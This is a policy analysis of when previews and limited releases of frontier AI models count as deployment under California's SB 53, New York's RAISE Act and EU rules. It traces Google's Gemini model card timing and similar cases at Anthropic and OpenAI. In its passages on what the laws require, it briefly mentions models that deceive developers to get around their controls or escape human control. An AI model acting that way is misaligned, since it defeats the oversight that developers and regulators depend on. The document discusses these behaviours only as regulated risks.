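Google's marketing would make it harder to argue that the experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro was a test, because Google promoted it more like a product. Google could respond that it had to publicize the model to attract testers.

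The definition has no minimum number of users, so a large audience does not by itself turn an evaluation into a deployment, though it is a clue to the company's purpose. If a company could have learned what it needed from 50,000 people but opened the model to hundreds of millions, it probably wanted something besides feedback. The argument that only a wide release reveals rare failures applies to finished models too, so it would justify calling every release a test.

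Price is also indirect evidence of deployment, since free access can be deployment and a paying customer may still be evaluating the model. But Google did not use paying customers' data to improve its products, so the paid preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro brought in more revenue than the free version while teaching Google less. A paid preview on those terms is much harder to describe as an evaluation.

The wording also leaves some doubt about whose purpose counts. The exception concerns making a model available for a purpose, which suggests the developer's purpose. But in the main definition, the activities listed after "for" (using, modifying or copying the model) are the third party's. If the exception works the same way, it covers only outsiders who are developing or evaluating the model. It would then cover a firm that Google hired to look for weaknesses, but not a student using the Gemini app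 to write an essay, even if Google learned something from the conversation.

Lawmakers probably had outsiders like that firm in mind, because the report that a large developer publishes at deployment has to cover the involvement of outside evaluators. Without an exception, giving those evaluators the model would count as deployment, and the report on their work would be due before they had started. The exception solves this problem without exempting releases to the general public.

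If collecting feedback were enough, the exception would also exempt most releases from the rule, since it has no time limit. A company could keep a popular model in preview for a year and then retire it without publishing a report. Google could reply that the exception would end at general availability, but neither law mentions that stage, and some previews never reach it.

A free preview open to the general public is therefore most likely a deployment, and a paid one almost certainly is. Developers have a better case that a preview is not a deployment when their contracts allow customers only to evaluate and test the model, as Google Cloud's standard terms for generative AI previews do. But a business trying out a model to decide whether to buy it evaluates it in a different sense than a safety tester does, and it is unclear whether both senses count. Google also exempts some previews, including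 Gemini 3.1 Pro, from those terms.

### How SB 1047 defined the moment

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have left much less room for this argument. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as the bill was formally called, did not use "deploy" as its trigger. A developer had to assess a model's risks before doing either of two things:

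- using the model for a purpose "not exclusively related to" training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law
- making it available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use"

An experimental release to the public would clearly have counted under the second test, which covered public use whatever the developer's purpose. The first test would have applied as soon as a company's own staff used an unreleased model for ordinary coding, because that use is not exclusively evaluation.

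Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, so developers can argue that the change from "exclusively" to "primary" was deliberate, and that lawmakers who had once written a rule for all public use chose a narrower one. This is the best textual argument for exempting some previews. Under the new wording, a release can serve several purposes and still be exempt.

It does not show that lawmakers meant to exempt previews for the general public. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. When a developer deploys a model, SB 53 mainly requires it to publish a document, so there is less reason to exempt early releases. *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists the controversial provisions that lawmakers dropped or softened, including a compulsory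 "kill switch", annual outside audits and duties that began before training. The list does not include the wording on deployment, though an exemption for public previews would have been a large concession to developers.

### Who could settle the question

No court or regulator appears to have decided how the exception applies to a public preview, and the available commentary does not settle the question. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), defines "deploy" without mentioning the exception and describes the required document as a transparency report "for each released model". Davis Polk similarly advises companies that New York requires them to publish documents "alongside new frontier model releases".

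These descriptions treat release and deployment as the same event, and so do parts of the laws. Developers must state the model's "release date" in a report that is due by deployment, which would be odd if the public could have been using the model for months by then. This supports counting a public preview as deployment. But the committee and the law firm were summarising the laws, not discussing previews, so their wording is only weak evidence.

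New York may be the first to clarify, through regulations, when a preview counts as an evaluation. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and can issue regulations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

California has no equivalent process for this definition. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. This review does not have to cover "deploy", and the department can only make recommendations. In California, an answer is therefore more likely to come from a lawsuit or a new law.

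### The report that deployment triggers

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model or at the same time. It has to include basic information, such as a way to contact the company, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. Large frontier developers must also summarise:

- their assessments of catastrophic risks from the model
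- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- other steps they took to follow their own safety framework

Both laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of model behaviour, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A developer does not have to report on bias or child safety, for example, though Google covers both in its model cards.

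Developers can put all this information in a model card. They can also remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

If SB 53 had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the model had been over the computing threshold, Google's report would have been due on 25 March 2025, when the experimental version came out. The first model card would have been about three weeks late. Even with the exception, it would still have been late unless the exception also covered the paid preview. Neither state offers an extension like the one in the EU Code.

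Both laws are stricter about when developers report than about what they test. The Assembly committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A developer that planned few tests would therefore have few results to summarise.

The main check on this is the developer's own safety framework. Large frontier developers must publish a framework and comply with it, so a promise to run certain tests before release becomes a legal duty once the framework includes it. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model.

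The safety policy that a state can enforce may differ from the company's best-known one. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Google promises in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework to test for dangerous capabilities before a model's first external deployment. California could enforce that promise only if Google had adopted it as part of its framework under SB 53.

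### Outside testing

Neither state requires outside testing before deployment. A developer has to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, and it could comply by saying they were not involved at all. Google could therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before giving it to UK AISI without breaking either law. But on the day of release, it would have had to disclose how much outsiders had been involved in its assessments. It might not have had to name UK AISI, since the duty concerns the extent of outside involvement.

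Lawmakers in both states considered requiring outside evaluation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events up to June 2026. California's legislators added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's included it in an early version of the RAISE Act but dropped it after fierce opposition. CSIS adds that Illinois kept the requirement in its own bill, S.B. 315, which had recently been approved.

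### New versions of the same model

A developer must publish another transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. Neither law defines the phrase. Large frontier developers choose their own method for determining when a change is substantial and must describe it in their published framework.

Companies often change a model between its preview and general availability. If the preview was a deployment, the developer owes a second report only if the finished version is substantially different. If the preview fell under the exception, the finished version is the first deployment and needs a full report, no matter how little it has changed.

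The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at hard hacking challenges than the earlier versions but still did not reach a critical level. A company whose method depended on critical levels could have treated it as the same model, while one that counted any marked improvement in a dangerous skill would have had to publish a new report.

Letting developers choose the method is useful because they know their own tests best and a fixed rule could soon be out of date, but they may set the threshold too high. They have to set it publicly, and if they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. A company that quietly redefined "substantially modified" to avoid reporting on a new preview would be breaking the law.

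### Duties that do not depend on deployment

Some duties apply even if a developer never gives a model to anyone outside the company, so the developer has less to gain by arguing that a preview is not a deployment.

Large frontier developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Their frameworks must also cover these risks, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The public does not see the summaries. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to make such assessments public, but legislators changed this in response to opposition, according to the Assembly committee.

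All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. These include loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if either causes death or injury. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, even if no one is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception could easily happen during internal use, before any preview.

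Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. A company that knowingly makes a false public claim that it has tested a model for catastrophic risks could therefore face a penalty whether or not it has deployed the model.

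New York also requires large frontier developers to register. They may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of their ownership, addresses and contacts. The statement does not cover the safety of particular models.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule set by the developer | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule agreed with the state |
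| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
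| Penalty for failing to register | No registration duty | $1,000 a day |

Each state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties. In New York, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that deployed a frontier model without a report would break the law but not face a fine.

A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, whereas the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%. A company in a hurry to release a preview might accept the $1 million fine, but a public finding that it had broken a safety law could do more damage. The company could easily avoid both by publishing a model card on the day the preview opens.

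### Federal efforts to override the state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order does not cancel a state law by itself; Congress would have to override the law, or a court would have to strike it down.

In 2025 Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

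The House draft would bar states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". California could argue that the ban doesn't cover its transparency report requirement because deployment triggers it. Developers could answer that California's law regulates the companies that develop models and that several of its duties apply before deployment. The meaning of "deployment" could therefore affect both when a state's reporting rules apply and whether the state can enforce them.

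*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. By the end of that month, Congress seemed unlikely to pass any major AI law before the November elections, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026). *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) had reported in June that states were increasingly passing their own AI rules despite Trump's warning.

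## When later Gemini previews were documented and tested

Since August 2025, Google has released four main Gemini language models as previews and published a model card for each by the first day of public access. In April 2025, by contrast, it said it would publish the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro at the production launch. Under that approach, people using a new preview could wait months for a safety document, and would never get one if Google retired the preview early.

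### Release dates and safety documents

Most release dates in the table come from Google's changelog. The card dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists when Google last updated each card, not when it first published the card. Delays of zero are reliable, because a card last updated on release day must have existed by then. Longer delays are upper limits, since Google may have published the card before its last update.

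| Model | First public access | Label at that point | Days until model card | Separate Frontier Safety Framework report | General availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash | 11 Dec 2024 | Experimental | At most 125 (15 Apr 2025) | None listed | 5 Feb 2025 (day 56) |
| 2.0 Pro | 5 Feb 2025 | Experimental | No card listed | None listed | Never |
| 2.5 Deep Think | 1 Aug 2025 | Subscribers only; "experimental" in May | 0 | None listed; results in the card | No entry in the changelog |
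| 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | Preview | 0 | Nov 2025 | Never |
| 3 Flash | 17 Dec 2025 | Preview | 0 | None listed | Not by 13 Oct 2026 |
| 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | Preview | 0 | None listed | Not by 13 Oct 2026 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 Mar 2026 | Preview | 0 | None listed | 7 May 2026 (day 65) |
| 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Generally available | 0 | None listed | 19 May 2026 (day 0) |
| 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | Generally available | 0 | Oct 2026 | 13 Oct 2026 (day 0) |

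"None listed" refers to Google DeepMind's safety page as of July 2026.

The figure for 2.0 Flash could be far too high, because an update date can be misleading. For example, Google opened the preview of Gemini Omni Flash, a video model, on 30 June 2026 and linked to its model card in that day's changelog entry, but the list dates the card 27 August. Someone using only the list could conclude that the card was 58 days late.

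Gemini 2.0 Pro is the clearest case of an experimental model that Google never documented. Google scheduled its shutdown for 9 December 2025, ten months after release. Google DeepMind's list of model cards has no card for it, only a footnote stating that Google released it "as an experimental model only". The footnote seems meant to explain the missing card, since it has no other obvious purpose, though Google does not say so.

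Gemini 3 Pro never reached general availability either, but Google treated it very differently. Although it was a preview for developers, Google put Gemini 3 into Search on the first day, which Fortune (2025) reported it had never done with a new Gemini model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) was ready that day and covered the training data, distribution and intended uses more fully than earlier cards. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is dated November, so it came out at most 12 days after the release. Google shut the model down after 111 days, so under its approach from earlier in 2025, the public might never have seen either document.

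Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in preview for much longer. According to TechInformed (2026), Google released it to consumers, developers and businesses at the same time. Google had still not declared it generally available 236 days later, when the company opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public.

Smaller and more specialised previews mostly follow the same pattern. Google had model cards ready for a computer-use model in October 2025 and a robotics model in July 2026 on the day each preview opened. The cards for two other previews may have come after the preview opened, by up to eight days for the video model Veo 3.1 Lite and up to six days for an earlier robotics model.

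Since May 2026 Google has mostly stopped using the preview label for its main language models. Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash went straight to general availability, with model cards published the same day. So did Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon in November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's changelog.

The label can also depend on how a customer buys the model. Google declared its text-to-speech model Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS generally available to developers on 22 September 2026. Six days later, Google Cloud announced the same model as a preview in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. If deployment began at general availability, Google would have deployed this model to one group of customers while still testing it on another.

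Google now publishes on time, but how much it publishes still varies. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page had a full report only for Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had been out for five months. Google's model cards only summarise its framework results, so readers get much less detail about the newer model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, compared with 17 for the April 2025 card with the dangerous-capability results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said in 2025 that it would publish a fuller report "once per model family", and one report each for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 fits that plan, but Google no longer waits for general availability to publish them.

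Bankston's worry about fine-tuned versions is still relevant. Google Cloud offers selected customers Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive, both adapted for cybersecurity work. Google DeepMind lists no separate card for either, though the main models' documents may cover them.

### Deep Think

Before the lawmakers wrote their letter, Google had taken a more cautious approach with Deep Think, a reasoning mode in which Gemini 2.5 considers several hypotheses before it answers. Google announced Deep Think in May 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was still a public preview, and called the mode "experimental". The company said it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and would consult safety experts further. It also planned to get feedback from trusted testers before making Deep Think widely available.

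About ten weeks later, on 1 August, Google opened Deep Think to subscribers on its most expensive plan, at $250 a month. According to Engadget's *Google rolls out its most powerful Gemini model yet*, the release followed feedback from the early testers. Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) the same day.

The card included a review under the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google carried out because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models, as The Decoder reported. Google found that Deep Think might have reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed only the threshold for cyberattacks.

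Google published this result on release day, so it must have run the tests before subscribers got the model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, nobody outside Google knows whether the tests or the release came first.

Deep Think's first ten weeks fit Doshi's description of an experimental release as a limited one for collecting feedback. Google called both Deep Think and the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", but it gave Deep Think only to selected testers and 2.5 Pro to everyone on the Gemini app. Google completed a safety review and a model card for Deep Think before releasing it more widely. It did not wait for general availability, which its changelog never records for this model. Google thus treated wider access as the point by which the safety work should be done, much as the lawmakers later asked it to.

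Google could reply that Deep Think was a special case, since it justified the extra time by saying that the model was "defining the frontier". It may have based the decision on the model's abilities and not on the number of users. A company can reasonably test its most capable models for longer, but Google had also introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most advanced model, so the same reasoning would have supported a slower release in March. Perhaps the alert for cyberattacks, or the criticism in April, made Google more careful by May.

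Google may have spent part of the ten weeks making Deep Think fast and cheap enough to sell, rather than on safety. The version it used at the International Mathematical Olympiad took hours to solve the problems there, while the public version is much faster.

Google took the same approach in November 2025, when it opened Gemini 3 Pro to the public but held back Gemini 3 Deep Think. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, it promised to give safety testers access to Deep Think before subscribers got it. Google DeepMind lists no separate model card for Deep Think, although the Gemini 3 Pro card may cover it.

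### Outside testing before public access

A model card published on release day can establish that Google finished its own tests first, if it contains the results. It does not establish when outsiders tested the model. Neither Google's changelog nor Google DeepMind's list of cards mentions outside safety testing. Google's announcements are more informative about four releases:

| Release | Who had access before the public | When the public got access |
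|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Trusted testers | About ten weeks after the announcement (paying subscribers only) |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Safety testers | After the testers, by Google's plan (paying subscribers only) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Trusted cybersecurity defenders; Google was also taking part in the US government's pre-release process | 13 days after the announcement |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | The US government and some trusted cybersecurity defenders | 13 days after the announcement |

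These groups did not all have the same job. A cybersecurity team that uses Argon to find flaws in its own software may report problems to Google, but it is not evaluating whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Google's Argon report does cover independent testing for weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation.

Google announced Carbon on 28 October 2026 in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). The US government and the defenders were testing it while Google refined its safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026). TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* noted that Google promised everyone else access "as soon as possible" without giving a date. Google opened the model to the public on 10 November.

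The 13 days between the announcement and the public release contained about nine business days. The EU Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, so evaluators who first got Argon or Carbon on the day of the announcement would have had less than half that time. They may well have started earlier, as Google's own staff did with Argon.

Some outside parties clearly had access to each of the two Gemini 4 models before the public did, but Google gave UK AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public had it.

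### Google's position since August 2025

Google does not appear to have publicly withdrawn the explanation Doshi gave in April 2025. In May 2026, Doshi discussed safety in Fast Company Middle East's interview *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026), including tests for sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users) and for the safety of AI agents. Doshi did not discuss release labels, but the interviewer did not ask about them, so the interview is weak evidence of Google's current view.

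The footnote about Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was still on Google DeepMind's list in November 2026, comes closest to repeating this reason. But it concerns a model from early 2025, and Google has not given the same reason for any later language model in the table.

Google has replaced the position in practice and changed some of its standard wording. At the top of the May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it promised a technical report after the series became generally available. The introductions to the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) omit that promise.

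In their letter, the lawmakers had asked Google for a definition of deployment and a timetable for publishing safety reports. Google partly met the first request in April 2026, when it defined "external deployment" in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. That definition covers public previews, but Google has not said that the definition determines when a report is due, and did not present it as an answer to the letter.

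Google has not met the second request in either its framework or the standard introductions to its model cards. However, publishing a model card late would probably break California's law if the law covers that model.

### Before and after the new laws

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Before August 2025, Google took 22 days to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seems never to have published one for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Every language model in the table that Google has released since August 2025 had a card on the day it was released.

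The dates do not fit neatly with the explanation that the laws shortened the delay. Google published the Deep Think card on 1 August 2025, one day before the EU duties began. The delay had already fallen to zero when SB 53 took effect, so that law could not have shortened it further.

A law can still change a company's behaviour before it takes effect. Two days before the Deep Think release, Google announced that it would sign the EU Code, and its staff must have been preparing for the new duties by then. SB 53 may have kept Google from returning to its earlier practices, but these dates would not show that effect.

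Other explanations fit the timing just as well. Reporters criticised Google in April 2025 and protesters in June, both before the Deep Think release. The lawmakers' letter came too late to affect that release but could have influenced the next one. Google's models were also becoming more capable and crossing more alert thresholds, which gave the company its own reasons to finish its tests earlier. Google might also have become quicker at writing model cards.

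The EU Code also does not explain this change well, because its deadlines apply to the report to the AI Office and not to the public summary. Google could have followed the Code and still published its cards late.

Releases that the laws probably do not cover can help separate these causes. Google's small robotics models, for example, are unlikely to reach SB 53's computing threshold, but Google published a card for one of them, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, on the day its preview opened in September 2025. That suggests a company-wide routine, though Google could have created it because of the laws and then applied it to everything.

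The comparison also covers very few releases, all from one company. The "before" group is especially weak because it includes only three models (2.0 Flash, 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro), and the dates for 2.0 Flash give only an upper limit on the delay.

There is better evidence that EU rules influenced what Google publishes. In its November 2025 framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google covered weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, with a more exploratory approach to misalignment. It organised the October 2026 report on Argon around the four risks the Code requires every signatory to assess: weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Argon report's title, "Safety & Security Report", also resembles the name of the Code's chapter. Google may have had other reasons for the new structure, but such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

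## Hard cases between internal use and general availability

The meaning of deployment still matters for releases that fall between internal use and a public launch, even though Google now publishes a model card on the day a main Gemini model opens to the public. In 2026, Anthropic gave its most capable model only to selected organisations, and OpenAI first offered a new flagship to a small group of customers whom the US government had approved. In 2025, OpenAI sold a research tool to its highest-paying subscribers for three weeks before publishing a safety report.

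### Five tests for deployment

The simplest test counts a model as deployed once its developer stops calling it experimental or a preview. This works for a prototype that a few contracted testers are examining, because the label matches how they are using the model. But it also lets a developer put off its duties while millions of people use a free public preview.

Companies sometimes publish safety reports even for models they label as previews. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview". In its safety report, the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, OpenAI wrote that it wanted "to better understand its strengths and limitations", which is close to the reason Doshi gave for Google's experimental releases. But OpenAI also wrote that it had run extensive safety evaluations "prior to deployment", so it apparently regarded a research preview as a deployment.

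Under a public-access test, like the one the British lawmakers proposed, a model counts as deployed when any member of the public can use it. Outsiders can check this, and the test sensibly counts a free public preview as deployment. It does not cover a powerful model that only selected organisations can use, even if they rely on it every day.

The state laws use a purpose test, in which access counts as deployment unless the developer grants it mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The test works well for contracted testers, however many there are. A free public preview is hard to classify because almost every early release is partly meant to gather feedback, and the developer knows its own motives better than a regulator does.

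Under a scale test, a release would count as deployment if it had enough users. This would separate a preview for hundreds of millions of people from a trial with a few hundred, a difference the other tests can miss. But a small release can be more dangerous than a large one. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners. A scale test would cover Fable 5 but could miss Mythos 5. Developers also rarely publish user numbers for a single model, so outsiders could not apply the test.

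The last option is to ask how much risk the access creates, given what the model can do and which safeguards it has. This would cover Mythos 5 despite its few users. The weakness of this option is that a developer has to assess the risk before it knows whether it has a duty to do so. A company that underestimates its model would wrongly conclude that it need not test it. For example, nobody knows whether an unannounced update to a live model made it more dangerous until somebody checks.

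### Eight cases

The table applies these tests to eight kinds of access. The scale column assumes a threshold of 10,000 people, including the developer's own staff. The last three columns give the likely result under the Seoul commitments, the EU AI Act, and the California and New York laws. They assume that these texts cover the model and that people in the EU can use it. "Clear" means the wording hardly supports the opposite reading, and "arguable" means lawyers could reasonably disagree. For the silent update, the results show whether the new version is likely to count as a new deployment.

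| Case | Label | Public access | Purpose | Scale | Risk | Seoul | EU | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy internal use | No | No | Yes | Varies | Varies | Yes (arguable) | No (arguable) | No (clear) |
| A few contracted safety testers | No | No | No | No | Usually no | No (clear) | No (clear) | No (clear) |
| Unnamed model on a public comparison site | No | Yes | No | Probably | Usually no | Yes (arguable) | Yes (arguable) | No (arguable) |
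| Waitlisted research preview | No | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Yes (arguable) | Yes (arguable) | Yes (arguable) |
| Selected organisations, for their own work | No | No | Yes | Usually no | Varies | Yes (arguable) | Yes (clear) | Yes (clear) |
| Costly subscription tier | Usually yes | Yes | Yes | Varies | Varies | Yes (clear) | Yes (clear) | Yes (clear) |
| Free public preview | No | Yes | Probably | Yes | Varies | Yes (clear) | Yes (clear) | Yes (arguable) |
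| Silent update to a live model | No | Yes, if each version counts | Yes | Yes | Varies | Arguable | No (clear) | Only if substantially modified (arguable) |

A developer may still have duties when a release does not count as deployment. For example, California requires large developers to report on risks from internal use, and the EU Code requires signatories to update their reports after some changes to a model.

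Entering a model on a comparison site is the best candidate for a public release that is not a deployment. On sites such as LMArena, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers sometimes enter unreleased models under code names. The purpose is evaluation, and visitors cannot choose which model answers them, although they can keep trying until they get a particular one. A public report on the first day would undermine the evaluation by revealing which model was taking part. The developer can still finish its own risk assessment before entering the model.

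How a preview with a waitlist should count depends on how the developer admits applicants. If it admits everyone in order of application, the release is a slow public launch. If it checks who the applicants are and turns some away, the preview is closer to a release for selected organisations.

### Selected organisations: Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

Anthropic published a full safety report on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, although it had decided not to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the decision was largely due to the model's hacking abilities. It could independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic offered it to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restricted its use to cybersecurity.

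The card is more than 240 pages long and was the first Anthropic had published for a model without a general commercial release. Before publishing it, Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, and used their results in its risk assessment. A public-access test would have required much less.

Anthropic used its terms inconsistently in the card. It wrote that it had decided to "release" the model to a small number of partners, but wrote in a footnote that the model "has not been released". It also wrote of "deploying" an early version to its own staff. If one company can use these words so differently in a single document, a pledge that leaves them undefined is bound to cause disputes.

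Anthropic said it published the card because documenting the model was important despite the limited access. California's SB 53 may have required it to publish much of the card's content anyway. Giving the partners access was probably deployment if the model was over the computing threshold, because they were outside organisations using it to secure software, not to evaluate it for Anthropic. The card also covers tests under the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for SB 53.

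OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 for a shorter period. On 26 June 2026, it limited the new flagship to roughly 20 customers at the Trump administration's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The company objected to this kind of government process becoming "the long-term default".

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on the same day. OpenAI described it as a report on its safety work "before deployment", which could mean before the limited preview or before the wider release. The card was early enough under either reading because OpenAI published it at the preview stage. OpenAI promised an updated version at general availability, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed 13 days later.

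A state regulator might find the GPT-5.6 preview harder to classify than Mythos Preview. OpenAI planned to keep testing the model during the preview and to coordinate closely with its partners, so it could argue that evaluation was the main purpose. But the government had asked for the restriction and OpenAI would have preferred a wider launch, so it is difficult to describe the preview as a test OpenAI designed to learn about its model.

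### A costly subscription: Deep Research

OpenAI launched Deep Research on 2 February 2025 for ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who could make up to 100 requests a month. The tool searches the web and writes long reports. It ran on an early version of o3, so paying customers were using a version of the model inside a product before OpenAI released o3 itself.

OpenAI launched deep research without a system card. A day later, it added a note to *Introducing deep research* (2025) saying it had tested the model, rated it "medium" risk and added safeguards against problems with web browsing. It promised a system card "when we widen access to Plus users". Willison (2025) noted on 25 February that Plus subscribers paid $20 a month and Pro subscribers $200. OpenAI gave Plus users the tool and published the card that day. TIME put the delay at 22 days, but it was 23 by OpenAI's dates.

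OpenAI tied its report to the release to the next group of users, whereas Google had tied its report to a production launch. OpenAI could say that the first group was small and that it limited their requests and watched them closely. It explained the Pro launch by its principle of "iterative deployment", under which it releases technology in stages and learns from each one, so by its own terms the launch was already part of deployment.

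A high price is a poor safety measure because it reduces the number of users without screening them, and $200 would not deter someone who seriously wanted help with a weapon. Anyone in a supported country who could pay could use the tool, and OpenAI added the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area three days after launch. Access through an expensive subscription is therefore public access, unlike access for vetted partners.

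Critics objected immediately. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary from that month, called the launch "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul commitments. It quoted Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who regretted the lack of a system card "or even any brief discussion of red teaming". OpenAI's note of 3 February briefly discussed its testing but gave no results beyond the overall rating.

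When OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) appeared, it gave the model a "medium" rating in all four of the company's risk categories: weapons, cybersecurity, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously. Medium was the highest rating at which the policy described in the card allowed OpenAI to deploy a model, so early users would have had good reason to want the details. The card describes safety work, including outside red teaming, "prior to releasing deep research". As with Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, readers can't tell whether that means before the first users had access or before the wider release.

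### Avoiding a report without disputing deployment

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model." A better definition of deployment would not have changed this, because OpenAI's argument was about which models the pledges cover rather than when the duties begin. The argument has some merit, since a report on a weaker model may add little to one on a stronger model. But the weaker model can have different safeguards, and a company with several strong models could use the same argument to leave most of them undocumented. The computing thresholds in the EU and state laws leave less room for this argument because they don't depend on how a model compares with the company's other models.

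A company can also treat a more powerful way of running a model as part of the same model. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but published a system card only for Thinking. The forum post *The current SOTA [state-of-the-art] model was released without safety evals* argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, and that, as far as its authors knew, OpenAI had not run safety evaluations on Pro. The post added that Pro models had lacked system cards since at least o3-pro.

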